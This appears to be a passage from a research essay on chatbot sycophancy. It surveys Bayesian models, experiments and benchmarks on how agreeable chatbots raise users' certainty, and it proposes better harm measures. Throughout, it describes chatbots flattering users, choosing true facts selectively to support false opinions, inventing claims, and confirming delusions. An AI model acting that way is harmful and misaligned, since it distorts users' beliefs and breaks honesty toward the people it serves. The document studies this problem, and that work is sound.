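The mistake is in the last step. To see its effect, suppose, with invented numbers, that many people are in Nadia's position, each 60% sure that Tom is hostile and 40% sure that he is only tired. Every example from the chatbot describes either cold or harmless behaviour. Hostile colleagues behave coldly 80% of the time and tired ones 20% of the time. A cold example should therefore raise a person's certainty that Tom is hostile from 60% to 86%, and a harmless one should lower it to 27%.

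Of these people, 60% tell the chatbot that Tom is hostile, and 80% of that group get a cold example. The other 40% say that he is tired, and 20% of that group get a cold example. In total, 56% get a cold example and 44% a harmless one, so their average certainty afterwards is 0.56 × 86 + 0.44 × 27, which is still 60%. The calculation doesn't depend on Tom, so the result is the same whether or not he is hostile. People voice guesses in proportion to their beliefs, so they get each kind of example exactly as often as they expect, and the examples cannot change their beliefs on average.

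If Tom were only tired, an unbiased source would give cold examples 20% of the time, and average certainty that he was hostile would drop to 39% after one example. With more examples, the reasoner would settle on whichever explanation best predicted what actually happens.

Although the average stays steady, each person's certainty can change a great deal. If Nadia keeps telling the chatbot that Tom is hostile, about eight of its next ten examples will be cold. Each cold example multiplies her odds by 4 and each harmless one divides them by 4, so her odds rise from 1.5 to about 6,100, or 99.98% certainty. The entire increase would come from examples the chatbot chose because of what she had said.

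### A puzzle about three numbers

By this argument, one-sided information is enough to raise an ideal reasoner's certainty. To test whether it does the same to people, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 of them a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants try to discover a hidden rule that the sequence 2-4-6 obeys. People usually guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and then test only sequences that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12.

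The rule here was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 presented the later sequences under one of five sets of instructions.

| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in certainty |
|---|---|---|
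| Took sequences from a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chose sequences that broke the person's guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% | no higher than +9.5 |
| Chose sequences that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ran the puzzle in its usual way | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

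These results favour one-sided information over repetition and flattery as an explanation for the rise in certainty. Everybody stated a guess three times, so repetition cannot explain the differences between groups. Flattery was not necessary, because certainty rose most with a chatbot whose instructions covered only which numbers to choose.

The rise was small, though, and most of the gap came from people losing confidence when a sequence contradicted them. The ordinary chatbot mainly spared people that loss. The 56.8-point fall is also less reliable than it looks, because 16% of the people in the group whose confidence fell never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

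Better evidence did not make people well calibrated either. Among those who saw sequences that contradicted their guess, the averages imply that people who found the correct rule lost about 50 points of certainty, while those who missed it lost 16.

Social verification is still a possible explanation, because a sequence that fits people's guess might feel like a sign that the chatbot has the same rule in mind. The experiment did not measure that feeling. People also had a sensible reason to treat the sequences as evidence, since the chatbot was running the puzzle, whereas Nadia's chatbot has no such inside information about Tom.

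### How an ideal reasoner goes wrong

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a longer conversation. An imaginary user wants to know whether something is true, for example whether vaccines are safe, and starts undecided at 50%. Each round goes as follows:

1. She voices one of the two possible opinions. The surer she is of an opinion, the more likely she is to voice it.
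2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

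Each report changes her odds by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false answer, she needs 12 more reports in its favour than against it. Chandra and colleagues call reaching this false certainty a catastrophic spiral, and they simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of π. With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened. They were reliably more common even when π was only 0.1. When π was 1, the chatbot amplified whichever opinion a user had voiced first, and half of all users ended up sure of the false answer.

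Some of this damage comes from invention rather than sycophancy, so the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random. It caused fewer spirals, because its inventions did not follow the user's opinion. They then forbade the sycophantic chatbot to say anything false. Spirals became rarer but still increased with π. When the user voices the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, so the sycophantic chatbot can support that opinion in 64% of such rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial one. By choosing among true facts, it can make the false answer look better supported.

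Spirals also became much rarer in a version where the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated π during the conversation. They were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, she noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the chatbot. A chatbot limited to true facts misled these warned users more often than one that invented things, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

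The title's "ideal" describes only how the unwarned user calculates, since she starts with a false belief about her source. The warned user correctly understands how the chatbot might behave, so probability theory limits how often she can be misled. Evidence that favours a false answer by 99 to 1 can turn up in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increases can be small but point out that a chatbot may have a billion users.

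This model leaves out company, so it is a second demonstration that selected information is enough to raise certainty. It cannot show what makes real people more certain. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed grand delusions while talking to chatbots and carried on even after they came to suspect flattery. In the model, such cases are possible but rare among warned users, so the men may also have had reasons to continue that had little to do with evidence.

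### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann turn their suggestion that users discount flattery into a formal model, which is more optimistic.

Suppose Nadia rates Tom's hostility at 70 out of 100 and a colleague rates it at 30. Each consults a sycophantic chatbot that has its own information about Tom and estimates his hostility at 50. It shifts its answer 10 points towards each user's rating, giving Nadia 60 and the colleague 40. If both expect this shift and correct for it, they recover the 50. If they then weight the chatbot's estimate equally with their own, Nadia moves to 60 and the colleague to 40, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20.

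In general, the gap changes by

w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap],

where w is the weight that users give the chatbot's estimate, here one half. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| Actual slant | Expected slant | Nadia ends at | Colleague ends at | Gap (originally 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 40 |

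The first row resembles the experiment's results for the ordinary chatbot, the second resembles those for people who seldom use AI and may not expect the slant, and the third resembles those for the extra-sycophantic version. The researchers built the model to fit these results, so the resemblance is not an independent test.

In the model, any useful information also reduces a person's uncertainty, even if it moves her away from her first opinion. This fits the finding that the ordinary chatbot made people surer of their final decisions.

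The two models disagree about how much warned users can recover because they make different assumptions about what the chatbot tells users. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the chatbot always reports its estimate with a shift added, so a user who knows the size of the shift can subtract it. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot withholds facts, which the user cannot reconstruct. Real chatbots can both shift their estimates and withhold facts.

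Tom is a difficult case for the discounting model. The chatbot's only information about him comes from Nadia, so it has no independent estimate. A user who understood this would give its answer no weight and would not become more certain. If Nadia becomes more certain anyway, she has either overestimated how much information the chatbot has or responded to something other than information.

Conlon and Schwardmann also compared what the chatbots wrote with what people decided. The share of arguments on the user's side predicted decisions best, followed by agreement and then flattery. Agreement still predicted decisions after the researchers accounted for the arguments. They suggest that agreement is itself informative, because an adviser's objection gives the user a reason to reconsider. Social verification would produce the same link, so this result fits both explanations. Flattery was also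 reliably linked to decisions in conversations with the extra-sycophantic chatbot, so social verification remains a possible explanation.

### Taking the facts away

If information changes people's minds, a chatbot that withholds it should have much less effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Just the Facts* (2026) with chatbots that argued against their users. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, wrote down their evidence, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Most then talked to a chatbot that tried to correct them. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

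| Experiment | What the chatbot did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First (1,290 people) | Argued with facts and reasons | 10.9 points |
| | Aimed to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| | Wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| | Took part in what participants thought was a debate | 11.9 |
| | Argued after the researchers had revealed its persuasive aim | 9.1 |
| | Tried to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
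| Second (903 people) | Argued with facts and reasons | 14.6 |
| | Sent a single tailored message | 11.8 |
| | Discussed something unrelated | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the chatbot without facts or arguments did reliably worse than the standard one. Warmth seemed to add little, since the chatbot that aimed to inform built much less rapport, by 1.4 standard deviations, but reduced belief just as much. Across conversations, people's beliefs fell further when the chatbot used more facts and evidence, but more rapport made no difference. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, although it gave people no chance to build a sense of a common view.

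The second experiment tested social support more directly by asking participants how many of the people close to them agreed with the theory. If agreement from others makes a belief feel like a fact, beliefs shared by more of those people should be harder to shift. The chatbot's effect was slightly smaller for such beliefs, but the difference could be due to chance. Even among the quarter of participants with the most support, belief fell about 7 points further than it did after an unrelated chat.

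Costello and colleagues also provide a small test of restating. Belief ratings averaged 82.5 among participants who gave them before writing down their evidence and 80.5 among those who gave them afterwards, so writing out the case did not make people noticeably surer. But people had probably explained these old beliefs before, and restating may matter more for a suspicion that is one day old.

The study is strong evidence that information matters when a chatbot changes someone's mind, but weaker evidence about agreement. Agreement alone may be enough for Nadia to keep a view, even though she needs reasons to give it up. The first experiment could detect only differences larger than half the standard effect, so it could have missed a modest contribution from warmth or trust. People with more trust in AI did change their minds somewhat more. The chatbot without arguments, which still told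 people that the theory was false, also lowered belief a little, so disagreement alone may have some effect.

### Warmth and bare agreement

The closest counterpart for agreement is the finding by Rathje and colleagues that validation without facts had little effect on political opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a similar result from Sun and Wang, who studied attitudes to self-driving cars. People trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with them without flattery, but their attitudes hardly changed.

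Bare agreement had a much larger effect on the witnesses to staged thefts, who became markedly surer when they heard that a co-witness had picked the same photograph. Information can explain the contrast, because the co-witness had seen the thief and a chatbot has no first-hand experience of anything. Social verification explains it too, because the co-witness was also a person with a view of the matter. But most of the witnesses who then heard that the report was a mistake stayed surer than they had been before the report, which is harder to explain by information.

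If certainty depends on company, a warm tone should matter, but the evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that warmth did not detectably change people's verdicts on a quarrel, even though a warm style can make a chatbot seem more capable of feeling. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, did find an effect. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, some participants' chatbots suggested a mosquito instead of the correct answer, a tigress from Champawat in India. Participants could look up the answers elsewhere, yet those with a warm chatbot went along with its mistakes more often than those with a neutral one.

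Yazan and colleagues think that warmth probably worked by making people less certain of their own judgement. If so, it made them rely on the chatbot without making them more certain. The chatbot also supplied answers rather than confirming opinions participants already held. The study therefore shows that a social cue can affect what people accept, but leaves open whether it can strengthen what they already believe.

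Flattery is the explanation for rising certainty with the least direct evidence. In the experiments on politics, sycophantic chatbots raised people's opinions of themselves, as this explanation requires, but it is unclear whether higher self-regard then makes people surer of a particular view. A researcher could test this by having a chatbot praise Nadia's writing and then asking her how sure she is of her view of Tom.

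### One AI agent or several

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) varied the number of AI agents people talked with while keeping the arguments the same. The 93 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which shared the participant's opinion on one topic and opposed it on the other. A single agent made all the arguments, while a group divided the same arguments among its members. If only the arguments mattered, the number of agents should have made no difference.

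When the agents disagreed with people, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points the other way. When the agents agreed with people, opinions became more extreme by 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. Five agents had a reliably larger effect than three, but one agent did not differ reliably from either group. These results give little reason to think that one agreeing AI has less effect than three.

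Participants who talked to five agents felt a stronger need to agree with them than those who talked to one, but did not report that the agents' opinions had informed their own to a greater extent. This is the best evidence here that AI agents can have a social effect beyond their arguments, but the effect looks more like pressure than a shared view. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique, though such feelings of exclusion came up almost only when the agents disagreed with people. The experiment was also small and recorded opinions rather than certainty.

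*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) included certainty among its measures. In the main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

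People usually became more confident after the advice, and the number of advisers made little difference. For the dating predictions, confidence rose from 3.50 to 3.81 on a 0-to-6 scale with one adviser, and from 3.58 to 3.79 with five. Agreement among the advisers mattered more. When three advisers gave the same answer about someone's income, people who had first answered differently switched to it 84% of the time, compared with 44% when the advisers were split.

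This suggests that people used the advisers mainly as sources of information, and some described counting votes. Others felt they had to go along with the majority. In a follow-up with 88 more people, Tsuchiya and Baba made the advisers seem more human, but on average this did not increase the pressure to conform. If people had been responding to company, advisers that seemed more human would probably have had more influence. But participants had no stake in these strangers and little reason to want anyone to see them the same way.

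Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in a group chat with three AI agents. Some participants faced three opponents, others had two supporters and one opponent, and a third group started with two supporters who changed sides one by one. On factual claims, people who faced three opponents changed their opinions most, and halfway through had also gained more confidence than people with two supporters. Having allies was evidently not what made people surest. Some participants dismissed their supporters as "yes-men" and treated the lone opponent as more independent, much as an ideal reasoner would discount agreement from a partner who tends to agree.

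The experiment had no group with a single agent and none in which every agent agreed with the participant. Even so, one of its results fits poorly with social verification. The number of opponents clearly affected opinions and confidence on factual questions, but its effect was less consistent on questions of value, such as which policy to prefer. Festinger's theory suggests the reverse, because people can check facts for themselves but can only consult each other about values.

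## Measuring harm to beliefs instead of counting agreement

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by counting how often a chatbot agrees with its users. The count covers only the chatbot's replies, but the harm to Nadia's beliefs also depends on whether she was right, how much her certainty changes and how long the change lasts.

### How researchers obtain a sycophancy rate

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, uses three benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run on a model:

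- In a pushback test, the researcher asks a factual question and then objects to the model's answer. The rate is how often the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one.
- In a mirroring test, the user states an opinion, and the rate is how often the model's answer matches it.
- In ELEPHANT, the user asks for personal advice. A second language model reads each reply and marks whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise. Each rate is the share of replies with that mark.

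*ELEPHANT* (2025) found that models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases and protected users' self-image far more often than people did. A later version also includes conflicts told from both sides and measures how often a model clears both of blame. Asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, and then whether they are getting shorter, similarly tests whether it will agree with opposite claims.

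The measured rate of sycophancy depends heavily on what researchers count. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, tests how chatbots respond to pushback on mathematics and medical advice. Iyer reports that 58% of the replies SycEval collected from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini counted as sycophantic. But *PARROT* (2025), which introduces another benchmark, notes that most of these replies changed a wrong answer to a right one. In those cases the user corrected the chatbot's mistake and was not misled when it agreed.

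Results also depend on how the test is worded. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) checked SycEval's finding that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than afterwards. At the two mildest levels, the early objection named an alternative answer and the late one did not. When the late objection also named one, small open models matched the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both objections named an alternative, the early one had less effect than the late one in three of five tests. Moving an instruction about the answer's format from the objection to the original question also made one model give in 19 points more often and another 8 points less often.

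A yes-or-no count also misses partial agreement. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure how far a model's apparent belief in a claim follows the user's. They wrote about 11,000 prompts on 349 claims, with users who ranged from doubtful to convinced but offered no new evidence. Two other models estimated how much belief each prompt and reply expressed. With belief measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), a score of 0 means that replies do not follow the user's belief, and 100 means that they follow it fully.

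In August 2026, scores for the leading models in ordinary conversation ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. At a score of 28, if a user goes from undecided to 90% sure, her odds rise from 1 to 9 and the odds expressed in the model's reply rise by a factor of 9^0.28, or about 1.85. A reply that would have sounded 50% sure now sounds 65% sure. All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing a sign that contained an inflated health statistic.

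### What the rates leave out

A mirroring test has no correct answer, so its agreement rate doesn't distinguish users who were right from users who were wrong. SycoDrift, a benchmark by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, labels how valid each user's claim is, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so that the grader can treat agreement with a sound claim as appropriate. This improves the count but still doesn't measure how the agreement affected anyone's beliefs.

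Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran benchmarks on four versions of one model and then tested them on people. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one was instructed to be strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 participants used one version to discuss stricter content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated their opinion and their confidence before and after each discussion.

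| Version | Correct after repeated pushback | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Discussions after which the opinion was stronger | Discussions after which confidence was lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| No special instructions | 60% | 25% | 28% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 41% | 28% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 63% | 26% | 10% |

The first two columns come from benchmarks, and the last two from people. The strongly sycophantic version was far worse than the ordinary one on both benchmarks, yet it did not strengthen opinions more often. Participants' average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no reliable difference between versions. People who talked to the accuracy-first version lost confidence more often than those who talked to the ordinary one. This was the clearest difference, although the overall test across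 all four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

The study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed moderate effects, and it had no group that skipped the chat. Its results are still a reason not to treat a difference in benchmark scores as a difference in harm. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are a similar reason for caution, since their ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic and still made people's choices more similar.

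Benchmarks also cannot show whether a change lasts. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week study of 1,364 participants, mainly about relationships. Some of them talked to a chatbot every other day and rated their certainty after each conversation. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than those who used the neutral one, and their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, which is some evidence that certainty does not build up steadily. However, participants discussed a range of personal topics, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, so the study does not show what happens when someone returns to the same suspicion every evening.

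### A score for beliefs

A measure of harm should depend on how sure people are and whether they are right. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, uses both. It is the squared gap between confidence and truth:

score = (c − x)²

Here c is a person's confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If Nadia is 75% sure that Tom was hostile, she scores 0.0625 if he was and 0.5625 if he was not.

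The harm from a chatbot is then the change in people's average score, minus the same change in a comparison group:

harm = (score after chat − score before chat) − (later score − earlier score in the comparison group)

A positive result means that the chat left beliefs worse than they would otherwise have been.

One belief is not enough for this calculation, because if Tom was hostile, Nadia's unearned rise from 60% to 75% improves her score. Over many beliefs, the luck averages out. If she is 60% sure that each of ten silences is hostile, and six of them are, her average score is 0.24. If an agreeable chatbot raises her certainty to 75% on all ten, her score improves on the six she got right but worsens by more on the four she got wrong. Her average becomes 0.2625, which is 0.0225 worse.

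The same result holds for any well-calibrated person whom uninformative agreement moves from confidence c₀ to c₁. A share c₀ of her beliefs is true both before and after, because the agreement changes nothing in the world. Her expected scores are:

- before: c₀(1 − c₀)² + (1 − c₀)c₀² = c₀ − c₀²
- after: c₀(1 − c₁)² + (1 − c₀)c₁² = c₀ − 2c₀c₁ + c₁²

Subtracting the first from the second gives c₁² − 2c₀c₁ + c₀², which is (c₁ − c₀)². The harm is the square of the shift, so doubling the shift quadruples the harm. For a move from 0.60 to 0.75, the harm is 0.15², or 0.0225.

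The table assumes that everyone moves from 60% to 75% sure. The same shift can have a different effect when people are not well calibrated.

| Share of beliefs that are true | Calibration before the chat | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Not sure enough | −0.0225 (better) |
| 60% | Accurate | +0.0225 (worse) |
| 50% | Too sure | +0.0525 (much worse) |

Flattery can therefore help a timid person by accident, and it does the most damage to someone who is already overconfident. *BASIL* (2025), which tests how models revise their beliefs, finds a similar effect in models. When a model responds too little to evidence, sycophancy can push it towards the right answer for the wrong reason.

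The score also improves when a chatbot provides useful information. If Nadia could consult an independent judge who was right 80% of the time, and revised her belief correctly whether he agreed or objected, her expected score would fall from 0.24 to about 0.16. Researchers therefore need to include the conversations in which a chatbot objects, because much of its value may come from them.

Comparing chatbot users with people who had no chat shows whether using the chatbot left them better off overall. Comparing them with people whose chatbot gave the same facts but took no side shows how much harm the agreement itself did. Users could end up better off than the first group but worse off than the second, if the chatbot's facts helped them more than its agreement hurt them.

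### Frequent agreement and large shifts

An invented example shows how much a sycophancy rate can differ from this measure. Suppose users are well calibrated and the other conversations leave their beliefs unchanged.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with uninformative agreement | 80% | 30% |
| Shift in confidence each time | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Harm each time | 0.0004 | 0.0225 |
| Average harm per chat | 0.00032 | 0.00675 |

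Model A gives uninformative agreement far more often than the other model, but it does about a twentieth as much harm. A company that chose the model with the lower sycophancy rate would pick the more harmful one.

The two quantities may be linked. Users who know that model A agrees with almost everything have reason to ignore its agreement, while model B objects often enough that its agreement sounds like a considered opinion. If a company makes a model agree less often, the remaining unearned agreement could become more persuasive, and the drop in the rate would then overstate the improvement.

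An average shift can also hide harm that falls on a few people. If model A leaves nine users in ten unmoved and shifts the tenth by 0.20, the average shift is still 0.02, but the harm each time is a tenth of 0.20², or 0.004, which is ten times the figure in the table. Researchers should therefore square each person's shift before averaging.

Repetition has a similar effect. Ten shifts of 0.02 do a total harm of 0.004 if they fall on ten separate beliefs, but 0.04 if they fall on the same belief and add up to a shift of 0.20. Whether Nadia's certainty fades overnight matters because it affects whether the shifts add up.

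### Studies that follow the user's belief

Researchers have used Brier scores to study sycophancy, but they scored the confidence of models rather than users. *PARROT* describes 2024 work by Anthony Sicilia and others on how a user's suggestions alter a model's calibration. However, several experiments on people already collect most of the data needed for the harm measure.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, read an AI's response and rated them again. The paper distinguishes a *belief switch*, in which someone changes sides, from a *belief shift*, in which someone becomes more or less sure. Highly confident responses shifted beliefs but were less effective at making people change sides, so recording only which side people ended up on would have missed part of their influence.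 The slider ratings and correct answers are enough to calculate Brier scores for the factual claims. However, the experiment varied how detailed and confident the AI sounded, not how sycophantic it was.

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) recorded both accuracy and confidence as people judged claims with AI advice. Confidence rose with every style of advice, including those that did not improve accuracy. The paper's three-step confidence scale, from "unsure" to "very sure", is too coarse for a Brier score, but a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy is the pattern that score should detect.

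In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. Quizzes before and after each task showed that students' understanding improved less with the sycophantic chatbot. Part of the harm was therefore improvement that students missed, and without the second chatbot, the study would have shown only that they learned something. Most of the students (71%) noticed no difference between the chatbots. The sample is small, and the researchers built the two chatbots to differ as much as possible whenever a student was mistaken, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to the effect of commercial products.

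### When nobody can settle the question

Researchers may never learn why Tom was silent, but they can still detect harm to beliefs if they recruit people on both sides of the disagreement. Suppose that Nadia is 60% sure that Tom was hostile and a colleague is 60% sure that he was not. Whoever is right, one has a squared error of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. If each consults an agreeable chatbot and becomes 75% sure of their own reading, the total rises to 0.625, whoever is right. The calculation requires people who are equally sure of opposite readings, or two groups that balance in this way. The paired conflicts that researchers already use to test models would suit it well.

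Other questions, such as whether Nadia should forgive Tom, have no agreed answer. Researchers can't compute a Brier score for these, but they can measure three other things.

The first is unwarranted certainty. Suppose researchers set a chatbot to say "I agree" whatever a person thinks, without adding any arguments. If the people who use it gain more certainty than the comparison group, the extra certainty is unwarranted, even though nobody can say who is right. The case is less clear if the chatbot also gives arguments, since some of them may be good.

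To measure openness to counter-evidence, researchers could add a step after the chat in which they give everyone the same strong piece of evidence against their view and record how far their confidence falls. Suppose the evidence should divide a person's odds by 4. If Nadia is 75% sure, her odds are 3, and they should fall to 0.75, which means she should be 43% sure. If she falls only to 60%, she has divided her odds by 2 and given the evidence half its proper weight on the log-odds scale. The size of the fall matters more than where she ends up, because someone who starts out surer should also end up surer.

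The three-week study instead used a questionnaire on intellectual humility and found almost no difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups. This result is mildly reassuring, but people may not know how they would react to evidence they have not seen.

The last is willingness to hear the other party. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that endorsing replies were less likely than disapproving ones to mention the other person in a quarrel or that person's perspective. That could explain why people became less willing to make amends. But in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, by the same team as the three-week study, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with a neutral one did. The disapproving replies may have produced much of the difference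 that Cheng and colleagues saw.

Sycophantic chatbots may instead make people less inclined to discuss the matter further. In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (an effect size of 0.26) and expected that being understood would take more effort (0.18). For Nadia, this could mean never asking the colleague who sat next to Tom. A direct test would offer participants the other person's account of the quarrel and count how many choose to read it.

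Researchers should report these outcomes separately. Adding them together would mean deciding how many points of certainty are worth one unheard colleague.

### What real conversations show

Experiments rarely capture what people talk about in private. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used other Claude models as raters to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They call the potential to distort beliefs *reality distortion potential*. It is severe if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information.

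Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 severe cases. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which is what Nadia asked about. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1% for software development.

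Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for helping them see the truth or acting on a conspiracy theory it had endorsed. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably a lower bound, since many users never return to describe what they did. But the figure doesn't measure how many people Claude misled, because some may have already held the belief just as strongly before the chat. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, with no earlier measure of the user's confidence in the belief and no comparison group.

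*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) follows people over much longer periods. It examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, and finds signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The logs show what was said in these conversations, but because every participant had reported harm, they cannot show how often equally sycophantic conversations end harmlessly.

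*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how long influence persists within such dialogues. The chatbot's estimated influence on the person remained correlated with its earlier level for nine of the person's messages, while the person's estimated influence on the chatbot remained correlated for four of the chatbot's messages. These estimates suggest that a chatbot's influence outlasts a single reply, but they do not show whether it lasts until the next day.

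User ratings are a poor substitute for any of this. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and even to those where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. In Naveed and Fain's study, people found the accuracy-first version less satisfying and less respectful than the others. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of consenting users how sure they are of something before they discuss it and again a week later.

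### An experiment to separate the causes

No study has yet measured felt shared reality, lasting certainty and accuracy together. One experiment could measure all three while varying four features of a conversation at once.

| What varies | The two versions | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of partners | One, or three who share out the same material | Whether numbers add anything beyond the arguments |
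| Label | A person, or an AI | Whether people must believe that a person shares their view |
| Content | Bare agreement, or agreement with arguments | Whether certainty needs reasons |
| Tuning | Participants know, or do not know, that the partner has instructions to agree | Whether people discount agreement they know to be automatic |

The two versions of each feature make 16 combinations. An AI would write all the replies, so only the label would distinguish a person from a machine. One further group would talk to a neutral partner, and another to nobody. The researchers would need to explain the deception to participants afterwards.

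Each participant would go through the following steps:

1. She reads an ambiguous account of a real meeting at which one man stayed silent. He has privately told the researchers why. She rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is that he was hostile.
2. She describes him to her partner or partners, who agree with her reading, whatever it is.
3. She fills in the SR-T, the questionnaire on sharing a view of one target.
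4. A week later, she rates the likelihood again and tries to write out the original account. Coders who do not know her group rate how hostile the man seems in her version.

The SR-T would measure whether she felt that her partner saw the man as she did. She would fill it in before the memory test, so a distorted memory could not affect her answers. The coders' ratings would show any recall bias, meaning that her recall leaned further towards her first reading than the neutral group's did. The delayed rating would show whether her certainty lasted, and researchers could use the man's own explanation to calculate Brier scores across many participants and meetings.

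If the AI label lowered SR-T scores but not certainty, the rise in certainty would not depend on a felt shared reality. If it lowered both, a felt shared reality would be a more likely cause of the rise.

Telling participants that the AI was tuned to agree is informative only if the study also distinguishes bare agreement from arguments. Once participants know that a partner must agree, its bare agreement is neither evidence nor a sign of an independent view, so both explanations predict little effect. Its arguments can still be good, so if certainty still rises after a disclosed partner gives them, information is the more likely cause. If certainty also rises after disclosed bare agreement, people are responding to agreement they know is meaningless.

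The experiment would be large but feasible. Every participant contributes to all four comparisons, so about 800 people across the 16 combinations would give an 80% chance of detecting any one feature's effect if it were 0.2 standard deviations. The same chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in one feature's effect due to another would require about 3,100 people. Reading about a stranger's meeting is less personal than brooding over a colleague, so the results might understate what happens to someone like Nadia.

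### Why sycophancy rates are still useful

An experiment of that size takes months, and companies release new models faster than that. Botas and colleagues collected about 201,000 replies from 18 models without recruiting users for the conversations. A company can run the same prompts on every version of a model before release, when a problem like the one in OpenAI's April 2025 update is still easy to fix and has not reached users.

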